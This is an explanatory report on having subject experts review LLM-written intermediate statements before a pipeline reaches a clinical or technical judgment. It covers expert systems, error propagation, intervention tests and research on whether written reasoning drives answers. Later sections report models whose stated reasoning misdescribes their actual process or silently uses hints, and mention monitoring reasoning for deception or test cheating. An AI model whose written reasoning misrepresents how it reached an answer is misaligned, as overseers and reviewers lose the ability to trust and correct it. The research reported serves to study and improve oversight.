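# Expert review of intermediate LLM-generated text in knowledge-based reasoning

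## How the pipeline works and where the expert stands

Expert review of intermediate text is a safeguard for systems in which a large language model writes facts, rules or case notes before the system reaches a judgment. A subject expert reads that text and corrects anything false before the system produces its diagnosis, classification or recommendation. Developers have used the method in cancer care and software tuning. The idea is older than language models, as physicians in the 1970s were already correcting the medical knowledge in diagnostic programs rule by rule.

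A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further towards answers that people find useful and correct. To answer a request, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. It doesn't look facts up unless a developer adds a search step, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

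### From statements to a judgment

A developer can ask the model for a judgment directly or split the work into a *pipeline*, a series of stages that each pass text to the next. In the pipelines discussed here, the model first writes *intermediate statements*, sentences meant to support the judgment, and a later stage uses them to produce the *final judgment*. That later stage may be ordinary program code or a language model. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model for both stages to answer everyday questions.

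One invented example will serve throughout. A clinic uses a pipeline to decide whether a patient may start a certain drug, and the model writes three statements:

- Rule: do not start the drug in a patient whose kidney function is below 30.
- Case fact: this patient's kidney function is 52.
- Inference: kidney function is no obstacle to the drug in this patient.

The numbers are filtration rates, which laboratories estimate from a blood test, and they do not apply to any real drug. The last stage concludes from these statements that the patient may start.

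Now suppose the patient's record holds two results, 52 from last year and 24 from last week, and the model has copied the older one. The case fact then contains a *factual defect*, which here means that an intermediate statement is false, unsupported by its source, out of date, too broad, or missing a needed condition. The old number affects the inference and, through it, the final judgment, which is called *propagation*. A physician who replaces 52 with 24 reverses the outcome, so the case fact is a *decisive statement*, one whose correction would change the final judgment.

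Suppose instead that 52 is right and the rule is wrong, because the true limit is 45 rather than 30. Correcting the rule does not change the decision for this patient, who clears both limits. But the clinic applies the same rule to everyone, so until the rule is corrected, it will keep approving the drug for patients between 30 and 45. A general statement like this is a *reusable rule*. The kidney result is a *case statement*, which is about one patient, so an error in it affects only that patient.

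*Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system much like this one, which the American company Color Health built to identify the tests that a patient newly diagnosed with cancer still needs before treatment. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, turns a written clinical guideline into a list of possible recommendations, a set of questions that decide between them, and a logical formula for each recommendation. For each patient, a model then answers every question with yes, no or unknown, and attaches an explanation and the relevant sentences from the patient's record. Ordinary code evaluates the formulas, so the same answers always yield the same recommendation. The expert can review the rules before the clinic uses them, and can also review the answers about a single patient.

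### What the expert may do

In *expert review*, as the term is used here, the reviewer can take four actions. *Accepting* a statement passes it on unchanged. *Editing* changes its wording or content, as when the physician replaces 52 with 24 or attaches a condition to the kidney rule. *Rejecting* removes the statement, so the later stage works without it. *Adding* supplies a statement the model left out, such as that the patient already takes a second drug that reacts badly with the first. Adding is the most demanding of the four because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A reviewer who only checks whether each statement is true will approve a list that is accurate but incomplete.

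Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, used a similar set of choices in a study of software configuration. Their model proposed up to ten claims about how a system's settings affect its performance, and an expert marked each one VALID, MODIFY, INVALID or UNSURE. The rule set included only valid claims and modified ones for which the expert had supplied explicit conditions. The experts could add rules in follow-up emails, where the researchers asked, for example, why a configuration that should have done well had done badly.

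Two of their exchanges show what the actions involve in practice. One claim concerned PostgreSQL, a database program. It recommended that anyone who switches off *fsync*, the setting that forces data onto the disk, should keep a second protective setting on to limit the damage. The expert rejected the claim, saying that this makes no sense if the goal is to limit damage. The researchers then deleted it without adding the opposite rule, which seems right because rejecting a claim doesn't establish its opposite. The other exchange concerned a simulation of software projects. The model had claimed that more change in a project's requirements probably raises both cost and idle time. One specialist objected that small, easily adopted changes don't have this effect, and narrowed the rule. A second specialist, working from the same list, marked the claim valid and kept it broad, so reviewers can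 disagree about whether a claim is too broad.

### Three practices that resemble it

Many organisations check only the final answer. A physician who sees only "may start" has to rebuild the reasoning from the patient's record before she can find errors in it. She may also approve a correct answer that came from a wrong rule. For example, if the rule sets the limit at 30 instead of 45, the patient at 52 still gets the right decision, but the rule stays uncorrected for the next patient.

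Model developers also pay people to mark the steps of a model's reasoning as right or wrong, often in mathematics. Those marks become training data, which changes the model's parameters and so affects how it handles later problems. An expert reviewer instead changes the text of a live case and leaves the parameters alone. For example, a physician corrects a number for the current patient's sake, whether or not the model later learns from the correction.

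Safety researchers read models' reasoning for a different purpose, to find signs of bad intent such as a plan to deceive the user or cheat on a test. A text can show no such signs and still be full of false numbers, such as an outdated kidney limit. A reader looking for schemes needs no medical training and will probably miss these errors.

### Expert systems and the price of a rule

The closest ancestor of this kind of review is the *expert system*, a program that stores the knowledge of a field as explicit if-then rules and applies them with a separate reasoning component. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed a specialist and entered the rules into the program. One such system, MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, questioned a physician about a patient with a bacterial infection, inferred the likely organisms and recommended antibiotics. The chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, from a 1984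 book on the MYCIN project, shows how a user added a rule to the 1974 version. The user typed the rule in near-English, the program translated it into internal code and back into English, and the user approved or changed the result.

A companion program, TEIRESIAS, helped an expert find the rule behind a wrong conclusion. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a full session. MYCIN had concluded that a bloodstream infection probably came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert disagreed about *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which gave weak support to *Pseudomonas* when the organism's broader family was unknown, and asked whether the rule was correct. The expert answered that it was, but that it should not have applied here because MYCIN should have worked out the family. TEIRESIAS then listed the two rules that could have done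 so and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert found both rules sound and agreed that they should have failed in this case. Since no existing rule covered the case, he typed in a new one. The program translated his wording into four conditions instead of the two he meant, so he corrected the translation.

In one session the expert accepted rules, added one and edited it. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, mention that TEIRESIAS also allowed deletion, the last of the four actions. Davis had created the fault by removing a rule beforehand, so the session illustrates the method but does not measure how often physicians find faults that nobody planted. The expert also started from a conclusion he knew to be wrong and worked back to its source, whereas reviewers of language-model text usually read the statements before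 any conclusion exists. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious disease specialists on the project never used TEIRESIAS routinely in its entirety.

The MYCIN team usually relied on a slower cycle. The expert told the engineer what to add or change. The engineer changed the rules, reran old cases and took any new problems back to the expert. The expert then tried fresh cases until something went wrong, and the cycle began again. Suwa and colleagues observed that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a rule base free of faults. For ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, they wrote a checker that tabulated the possible combinations of conditions and flagged those that no rule covered. It found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also proposed at least one rule for a combination that made no medical sense, so an expert still had to review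 the output.

Building rules with experts took time. Srinivasan and Menzies, citing a 1992 paper on an expert system for raising pigs, report that knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected to get five to ten rules per expert per day. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* (1981) gives first-hand figures that are similar or slightly lower. The first 170 rules of SACON, their system for advising engineers on structural analysis, took about four hours each to formulate and implement, and later rules took about two hours each. At those rates, an eight-hour day produced two to four rules. CLOT, a prototype for bleeding disorders, took only about one person-hour per rule, but its expert was a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had yet refined the rules.

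Much of the effort went into predicting what else a change would affect. Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* describes a thyroid-diagnosis system in routine use since 1984. As the system grew, its maintainers could add only about two rules a day. After they rebuilt it with "ripple-down" rules, they could add about ten an hour. The expert now repairs an error by attaching a single exception to the rule that caused it, and has to compare the new case only with earlier cases that fell under that rule. With the same knowledge of thyroids, the expert could add rules faster because each change had fewer consequences to check.

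Language models have made drafting rules almost effortless. Srinivasan and Menzies sent their specialists up to ten finished claims in a first email, roughly what an expert in the 1980s might have produced in a day or two of interviews. The expert's remaining work is to read the rules, and they may approve a polished rule without thinking it through as they would have had to when dictating it. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called *automation bias*.

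### The case for the safeguard

The argument for expert review rests on five premises, which the later sections test against the evidence.

1. The final judgment depends on the intermediate statements. If the last stage would approve the drug whatever kidney result the text contained, correcting the result would achieve nothing.
2. False statements cause a material share of wrong judgments. A pipeline can also go wrong by drawing a bad inference from true statements, and correcting facts does not cure that.
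3. Experts notice false statements. The *catch rate* is the share of defective statements that a reviewer identifies. A *false alarm* is a sound statement that the reviewer marks as defective.
4. Corrections carry through to the final judgment without adding new errors.
5. The loss that review avoids exceeds what review costs, in experts' time and in delay.

Some made-up figures show how the premises combine. Suppose the clinic's pipeline handles 1,000 patients and misjudges 100 of them, 60 because of a false statement. If the physicians catch the false statement in half of those 60 cases, and their correction fixes the final judgment in four out of five of the cases they catch, review repairs 24 judgments. If false alarms and clumsy edits also spoil 10 judgments that were right before, errors fall from 100 to 86, and the clinic has paid physicians to read the statements for all 1,000 patients.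 Whether that is worth the expense depends on how much harm each error does. Better reviewers would help, but even if they caught every false statement, fixed every judgment it had affected and made no new mistakes, 40 errors would remain because false statements didn't cause them.

The first premise has changed most since MYCIN. In MYCIN, code computed the conclusion from the rules, so TEIRESIAS could identify the exact rule behind a mistake. Color Health's system keeps that property by leaving the last step to code. When a language model also performs the last step, it draws on both the reviewed statements and its training, and only experiments can show how much the statements influence the conclusion.

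## How a factual error in a statement reaches the conclusion

A physician who reads the clinic's statements looks for five kinds of factual defect. The table gives one example of each. In every example, the true kidney limit is 45, and the drug's maker has tested the drug only on adults.

| Defect | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False | Do not start the drug if kidney function is below 30. | The limit is 45. |
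| Unsupported by its source | The patient has never reacted badly to this drug. | The record does not mention reactions. |
| Out of date | The patient's kidney function is 52. | That was last year's result, and last week's was 24. |
| Too broad | Anyone with kidney function above 45 may take the drug. | Nobody has tested it on children. |
| Missing a condition | Do not start the drug if kidney function is below 45. | The limit is 60 for patients who take a certain second drug. |

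An unsupported statement may still be true. For example, the patient may never have reacted to the drug, but nobody can tell from the record. Overbroad claims and missing conditions overlap, because people usually narrow a broad claim by adding a condition. A missing condition can also make a rule too strict, for instance if the drug is safe for patients on dialysis but the rule does not exempt them.

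*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories, sorting the faults that scientists found in a model's answers about the scientists' own papers into 20 patterns. Some of these, such as invented technical terms and fabricated citations, are types of false or unsupported statements, while others, such as a failure to combine several papers correctly, are not defects in any single statement.

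### Wrong conclusions from true statements

If the text correctly gives the limit as 45 and the patient's kidney function as 42, but the model infers that kidney function is no obstacle, the inference is faulty. A bad final weighing is harder to pinpoint. Suppose the patient's kidney function is 47 and falling, and an equally good drug carries no risk to the kidneys, but the pipeline still recommends the first drug because it costs a little less. The physician can object to that recommendation, but the text contains no false sentence for her to correct.

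Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, separated these stages in 940 medical calculations. In each, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a figure such as the kidney filtration rate. A second language model graded the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the answer. In this report's terms, the formula is a reusable rule, the values are case statements and the arithmetic is inference. Typical failures they list include using yesterday's blood result and omitting the factor of 0.85 that one kidney formula requires for women. The second of these is a missing condition.

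When an answer had to pass all four checks, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of its right answers had therefore come from wrong steps. The fall was also partly due to stricter scoring, which allowed little more than rounding, while the older scoring accepted any answer within 5% of the correct value. Wang and colleagues then had the model look up formulas in a library and leave the arithmetic to program code. GPT-4o's score on the questions that use an equation rose from 43.9% to 64.4%. Over a third of those cases still failed, and misread patient values were among the causes.

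### How small error rates add up

Suppose a judgment needs *n* statements, and each is false with probability *e*, whatever the others are like. One statement is true with probability 1 − *e*, and all of them are true with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The probability that at least one is false is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If 3% of statements are false and a judgment needs ten, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26.3%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a chain can grow before the chance that it contains no errors falls below a chosen level. At 3% per statement, that chance drops below one half at 23 statements. To keep 95% of ten-statement judgments free of false statements, the model could get only about one statement in 200 wrong.

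The formula does not require errors at different steps to be fully independent. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of product for chains in which a checker accepts or rejects each result before the next step builds on it. They assume only a limit on each step's error rate when all earlier steps are correct. The 26.3% would therefore still hold if a model made many more mistakes after its first one, provided that 3% is its error rate before that first mistake. They also prove that allowing more retries after a rejection makes the chain less likely to stall but does not make the accepted results more reliable.

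Usually, however, a developer knows only the average error rate over all statements, and the share of judgments containing a false statement then depends heavily on whether errors cluster. Suppose one patient record in ten is a bad scan, and the model gets 30% of the statements from those records wrong and none of the others. The average error rate is still 3%, but only 9.7% of judgments contain a false statement. Those judgments contain about three false statements each, so a physician who finds one should look for more.

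*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) applies the same formula to a chain of automated judges that check medical text, but it wrongly states that correlation between their errors raises the total error rate. If each judge's error rate is fixed, positive correlation makes the errors overlap and lowers the chance that at least one occurs. Correlation does harm when one judge is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because both then miss the same ones.

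### Errors that do no harm

The formula counts every false statement, but many false statements don't affect the conclusion. If only three of the ten are decisive, the chance that at least one decisive statement is false is 8.7%. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and Dong (2025) use this idea to argue against pessimistic forecasts about long model outputs. In their model, whether a text is correct depends almost entirely on a few key points, which have their own error rate. They estimate that roughly 5% to 10% of text fragments depend on distant context. The share of statements that matter is presumably much higher in a list of ten that a model has selected for their bearing on a decision.

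*Dementia-R1* (2026) audited the values that a language model had extracted from 600 clinical notes and found 1.83% of them wrong. In some cases, a result was attached to the wrong date. Even far higher error rates barely changed the later dementia forecasts. But the extracted values served as targets for training a model, where the many other values reduce the effect of a wrong one, which doesn't happen when a physician is deciding about one patient.

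Two errors can also cancel. Suppose the patient's kidney function is 40, below the true limit of 45, so she should not start the drug. The pipeline gives the limit as 30 and miscopies her result as 24, so it correctly rejects the drug. If a physician corrects her result to 40 but leaves the limit at 30, the pipeline will wrongly approve the drug.

### Statements that flipped an answer

To learn what share of wrong judgments false statements cause, someone has to examine the statements that changed an answer. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2021 study of generated knowledge prompting. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, five worked examples and had it write up to 20 statements for each question. A second model then answered the question once without help and once with each statement, and the system kept the answer that the second model gave the highest probability. For example,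 the second model answered yes when asked whether golf is partly about getting a higher total than the others, but no when also given the statement that the player with the lowest score wins.

The method raised accuracy from 64.1% to 72.5% on questions about everyday numbers and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science. Each answer depends on a single statement, which is easy to identify. But the method will choose a false statement that makes one answer much more probable over a true one that leaves the probabilities close together.

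The researchers then sampled up to 50 statements from each of these two sets of questions, where a statement had turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Two specialists in language technology judged whether each statement was factual and whether it was helpful, without knowing which way the answer had changed. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the statements that had corrected an answer and were judged helpful, 95% were factual. Of those that had made an answer wrong and were judged harmful, 86% were not factual.

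The second figure, 86%, doesn't measure how often false statements do harm, because the sample includes only statements that flipped an answer. The figure could be the same whether one false statement in two flips an answer or one in a thousand. It is also partly true by definition, because the raters had to call a statement harmful if it contradicted the right answer or supported a wrong one, and a statement that does either is usually false.

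Of the statements that misled the model, the raters judged 21% helpful and only 39% harmful. Of all the statements sampled, 83% were factual and 72% were helpful. The published percentages imply that at most about 30 statements misled the model, and that between a third and a half of those were false. The rest were true, but the model still answered wrongly after reading them. The sample is small and the model is old, but the figures suggest that a perfect fact-checker would have prevented at most about half of these errors.

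Cao and Jiang (2024), in *Knowledge Generation for Zero-shot Knowledge-based VQA*, applied the method to questions about images. In one family of answering models, the smallest gained 7.4 points from the generated statements and the largest gained only 1.7, perhaps because the largest already contained more of that information. A second family did not show this pattern.

### When the model knows better

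A false statement can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested this with questions that each model could answer correctly without help. Each model received a set of facts from a database, but false facts replaced the ones leading to the answer. The prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge and told it that neither source was automatically right. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%.

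The two models had similar scores for correct answers but failed in different ways. Qwen mostly repeated the false fact and answered 72.4% of the questions wrong. Llama mostly declined to answer (68.2%) and was wrong on only 19.9%, so the false fact reached its conclusions much less often. Removing a needed fact did much less harm than falsifying it, and both models still answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

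Pham Van and Tran also built a system in which the model first writes separate notes from its own knowledge and then weighs them against the supplied facts. This raised the share of correct answers under false context to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. Intermediate text can therefore improve a judgment as well as harm it. Both models are fairly small, and Qwen ran with its extended reasoning switched off. By design, the answers also depended directly on the planted facts, so ordinary errors should do less damage on average.

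Wrong answers in a conversation can mislead stronger models too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about shapes in space, accuracy fell by 39% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. On programming problems, it fell by 45% and 36%, respectively. Whether a model could reliably solve a problem on its own was a poor predictor of whether it would still solve it after reading a wrong answer.

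In Nam and colleagues' tests of three small open models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped by between 10% and 42% after one planted mistake and by between 24% and 62% after five. However, the planted mistakes were complete wrong answers, which a model can copy. The clinic's outdated 52 has to pass through a rule and an inference before it reaches the conclusion, and the model could detect the error at either step.

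### How one error leads to more

A false statement can also make later statements worse. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task so simple that most models almost never fail at its first step. The model has a list that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones and chose what share of these were wrong. They then checked whether the model did the hundredth addition correctly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

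The model made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Because the model works by continuing text, it can continue a pattern of mistakes in its history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that this evidence is limited because the histories were invented, so their errors could not affect anything outside the text. In a real clinic, the error may already have led to a prescription.

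*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces how one error leads to another in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. The researchers used language models to find the errors and to judge which earlier error had led to each. In first attempts at hard competition mathematics, the model Qwen3-8B made on average about seven separate starting errors, each of which led, directly or indirectly, to about six more. On easy school problems it made about one, which led to one more. When the researchers corrected a later error, the error that had caused it kept producing new ones. Correcting the starting error slowed the spread of new errors, even after others had branched from it. A physician who strikes out "kidney function is no obstacle" but leaves the 52 in place can expect the model to draw the same inference again.

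In an experiment in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), early errors reduced the accuracy of final answers the least. A wrong number inserted in the second step of a school mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 14.64%, and one inserted in the fourth and last step lowered it by 51.69%. After an early error, the model still has some steps left in which to recover, but after an error in the last step it has none. This result is compatible with that of Jiang and colleagues, because they counted later errors and this experiment measured final answers. For a reviewer with little time, checking the copied kidney result is the better way to prevent further errors, but a false sentence just before the judgment is more likely to affect the conclusion.

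In tests by Sinha and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before they reply, kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when errors had been planted in every earlier reply. Thinking does not protect every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and still lost accuracy in the tests by Nam and colleagues. The Qwen3 models seem to have kept their accuracy because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier replies, and deleting the history helped other models in much the same way. In a pipeline, a last stage that does not use the notes is protected from their errors but also cannot benefit from a physician's corrections to them.

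## When the conclusion does not depend on the reviewed text

Comparing the clinic's notes with the final judgment can't show whether the judgment depends on the notes. Suppose the notes give a kidney function of 24 and a limit of 45, and the pipeline refuses the drug. The refusal agrees with the notes, but the model may have read the 24 in the patient's record, and it might have refused the drug whatever the notes contained.

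Finding out requires an *intervention test*, in which someone changes one statement, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the judgment to see whether it changes. The edit must be one that ought to change the judgment. Changing 52 to 24 should turn an approval into a refusal, but changing 52 to 50 leaves the patient above the limit, so an unchanged judgment would not show whether it depends on the statement. The tester should also rerun the judgment on the unedited notes a few times to see how often it changes without an edit.

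### Two patients, two failures

Suppose the last stage is a language model that receives both the notes and the patient's record, which contains last year's value of 52 and last week's value of 24. The notes wrongly give 52, but the model uses the 24 from the record and correctly rejects the drug. When the physician corrects the notes, the model still rejects the drug, but not because of her correction.

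Models sometimes correct their own errors without saying so. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to add up the perimeter without mentioning the change.

The same behavior is harmful with another patient. The notes again give 52 instead of 24, and the model approves the drug. The physician enters 24 and reruns the judgment, but the model takes the old 52 from the record and approves the drug again. Unless she checks the new output, she will believe she has stopped the prescription when it is still going ahead.

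Even a changed judgment can mislead the tester. *Position, Not Provenance*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about medical images, notes that these models tend to defer to any text they receive. It therefore treats a changed answer as ambiguous, because the model may have used the content of the edit or merely deferred to text that looked authoritative. The difference matters to the physician because a model that defers to any text will also defer to the false statements she missed.

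### Three ways to build the last stage

Ordinary code that applies fixed rules to the approved statements gives the firmest guarantee that the conclusion depends on them. If the physician enters a kidney function of 24, the code compares it with the minimum of 45 and refuses approval, and nothing else can influence the result. Color Health's oncology system works this way. However, somebody must turn every relevant consideration into a rule. Unless a rule covers trends and alternatives, the code will approve a drug for a patient whose kidney function is 47 and falling, even if the patient could take an equally good drug instead.

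Fixed rules also depend on the values they are given. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses code to check a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. A language model extracts the values from the reasoning, and unless it misreads them, any answer the system returns satisfies all the checks. If the reasoning still fails after a set number of corrections, the system returns no solution, so a clinic using it would need someone to handle the unanswered cases.

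A second option is a language model that is given only the approved notes. It can take a falling trend into account without a special rule, and it can't retrieve the old value of 52 from the record. But it still has what it learned in training, so if the physician raises the limit from 30 to 45, it may keep applying 30. Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. The last stage also can't recover anything the notes omit, so if they leave out the patient's second drug, the reviewer has to notice.

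Hiding the record makes the answer depend more on the notes, but it doesn't make the notes a description of the model's thinking. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that neither influence on the answer nor accuracy about the thinking guarantees the other. A text could accurately record a process that had already settled the answer, so editing the text would change nothing. A reviewer needs her edits to affect the answer, whether or not the text accurately describes the computation.

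The least restrictive design gives the model both the notes and the record. The model can then reach a sound judgment even when the notes are wrong, as with the first patient, and can use facts that the notes left out. But the clinic can no longer be sure that a correction to the notes will be reflected in the model's judgment.

### What happens when researchers edit the checklist

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this loosest design on twelve open models. They chose four tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the intermediate text into an answer, so each edited text has one correct answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the score is the sum of the true items' weights. They planted errors in correct checklists, replaced wrong checklists with correct ones, and asked the models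 for the final answer again.

The models gave answers that matched their own text much more often than they followed edits to it. On a fact-checking task, Qwen3-14B's verdict matched its original checklist in 86% of cases, but it matched both the original and the edited checklist in only 46%. The average gap across models was around 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

Larger models were not reliably better at following edits. When the task was to predict the output of a short program, the answer from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17%. The model could see the program, so it presumably didn't need the trace to work out the answer. In chemistry grading, where models did badly without a usable rubric, the strongest ones followed edits much more consistently. A model seems most likely to bypass the reviewed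 text when it has another good way to reach an answer.

The most forceful instructions to give the checklist priority raised Qwen3-8B's score for consistency before and after the edit from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited text raised the chemistry score to 73% but did not help with fact-checking.

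Having a program do the final calculation worked far better, and the gap shrank to less than three points in most combinations of model and task. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation. However, using a program also prevents the model from substituting its own answer, so the improvement alone can't separate the two causes. Either way, the result supports using fixed rules wherever the judgment can be written as rules.

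The researchers switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. The models also followed planted errors more often than corrections, so a designer who tests a pipeline only by planting errors will probably overestimate how often it follows a physician's corrections.

### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

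Most research on this question concerns a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Researchers call that text *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Many developers assume that it does. Of the 35 medical papers in Barez and colleagues' sample, 14 built a method or safety argument that would fail if the chain of thought were unfaithful.

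In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. This lowered models' accuracy by as much as 36% on later questions, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, removed steps and inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the same answers. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies, but later researchers have kept the methods.

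In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The table shows the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
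| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma almost always recovered from the error on school mathematics, which was easy for it, but often followed the error on harder tasks. The kind of error mattered much less than the task. Altering a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of continuations on school problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. DeepSeek's model, which was trained in extended reasoning, followed the errors much less often.

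The hard-reasoning figures are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and put the hard-reasoning rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. That was still higher than the rates they found for knowledge questions (15%) and school mathematics (0%). All three models are also small. Early errors led to wrong answers more often than late ones, the opposite of the result in the earlier experiment on school mathematics, so a statement's position does not reliably predict its influence.

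Medical questions can resemble the easy end of this range. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning of 14 models on medical multiple-choice questions by cutting it in half, deleting or reordering steps, swapping a key word or inserting a neutral sentence. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and GPT-4o scored 85% with or without these changes. At the median, the nine general and medical open models were also about as accurate without any written reasoning.

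Xu and colleagues call such reasoning *decorative*, meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. They note that decorative text doesn't necessarily misdescribe the model's process and may still help a reader check the answer. Their averages are limited evidence, because individual answers may have changed in both directions and only the swapped word was likely to put a false claim into the text. Real notes about an unfamiliar patient also contain facts that a model can't know from training.

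The later part of a reasoning model's text may have little effect on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each answer as several families of reasoning models worked. The models typically switched from passing guesses to a stable answer well before the reasoning ended, often within one step. Stopping at that point shortened the text by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Unedited text after that point therefore contributes little, but the study followed only the models' own reasoning, so it doesn't show that a correction there would fail.

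A model may follow a text even when it can answer correctly without it, as Pham Van and Tran found in their tests with false facts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for written reasoning. Two versions of a model each solved ten problems unaided. When given wrong reasoning for the same problems, one version repeated the wrong answer from that reasoning on all ten and the other on seven, though ten problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

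### Does a hard task force the model to use its text?

Barez and colleagues argue that a language model's written steps need not be the computation that produces its answer. A model processes many things in parallel, while a sentence describes one of them. The model also often has several routes to the same answer, so if one fails another can take over. For example, researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found it using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one.

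Intermediate text can help a model even when its content is meaningless or wrong. In some experiments, models that produced a row of dots before answering solved problems they had previously failed, and models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So a developer who finds that written notes improve accuracy still doesn't know whether the answer depends on the notes' content.

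The reply is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next fragment of text, so for a longer calculation it has to write down partial results and read them back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model might have used the clue without showing the steps or mentioning the clue.

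A 2025 Anthropic study had found that models were on average less faithful on harder questions, which seems to conflict with this result. But the hints in that study gave the answer away, so a model could use one without writing anything, however hard the question was. The two findings are compatible if what matters is the difficulty of the step that the model leaves out.

Some direct evidence indicates that correcting necessary steps affects the final answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program checked equations while models solved mathematics problems. When an equation was false, the program reported the error to the model, which then continued from there. Among answers that contained a detectable error, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

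However, harder tasks do not strengthen dependence in every model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models tasks that required two to six lookups in a row. They replaced the model's internal activity at a step, rather than the step's text, with activity from a run in which that step had a different result. In Qwen3-4B, this produced the answer implied by the new result 77% of the time, whatever the number of lookups. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. The test counted only the exact implied answer as a success, so the drop may only mean that the smaller model made more mistakes after the change.

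Editing the text produced the implied answer more often, in 88% of cases for Qwen3-4B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's computation depends on the stated steps. That matters for studying how the model thinks, but a physician edits text, so the 88% figure is more relevant to her.

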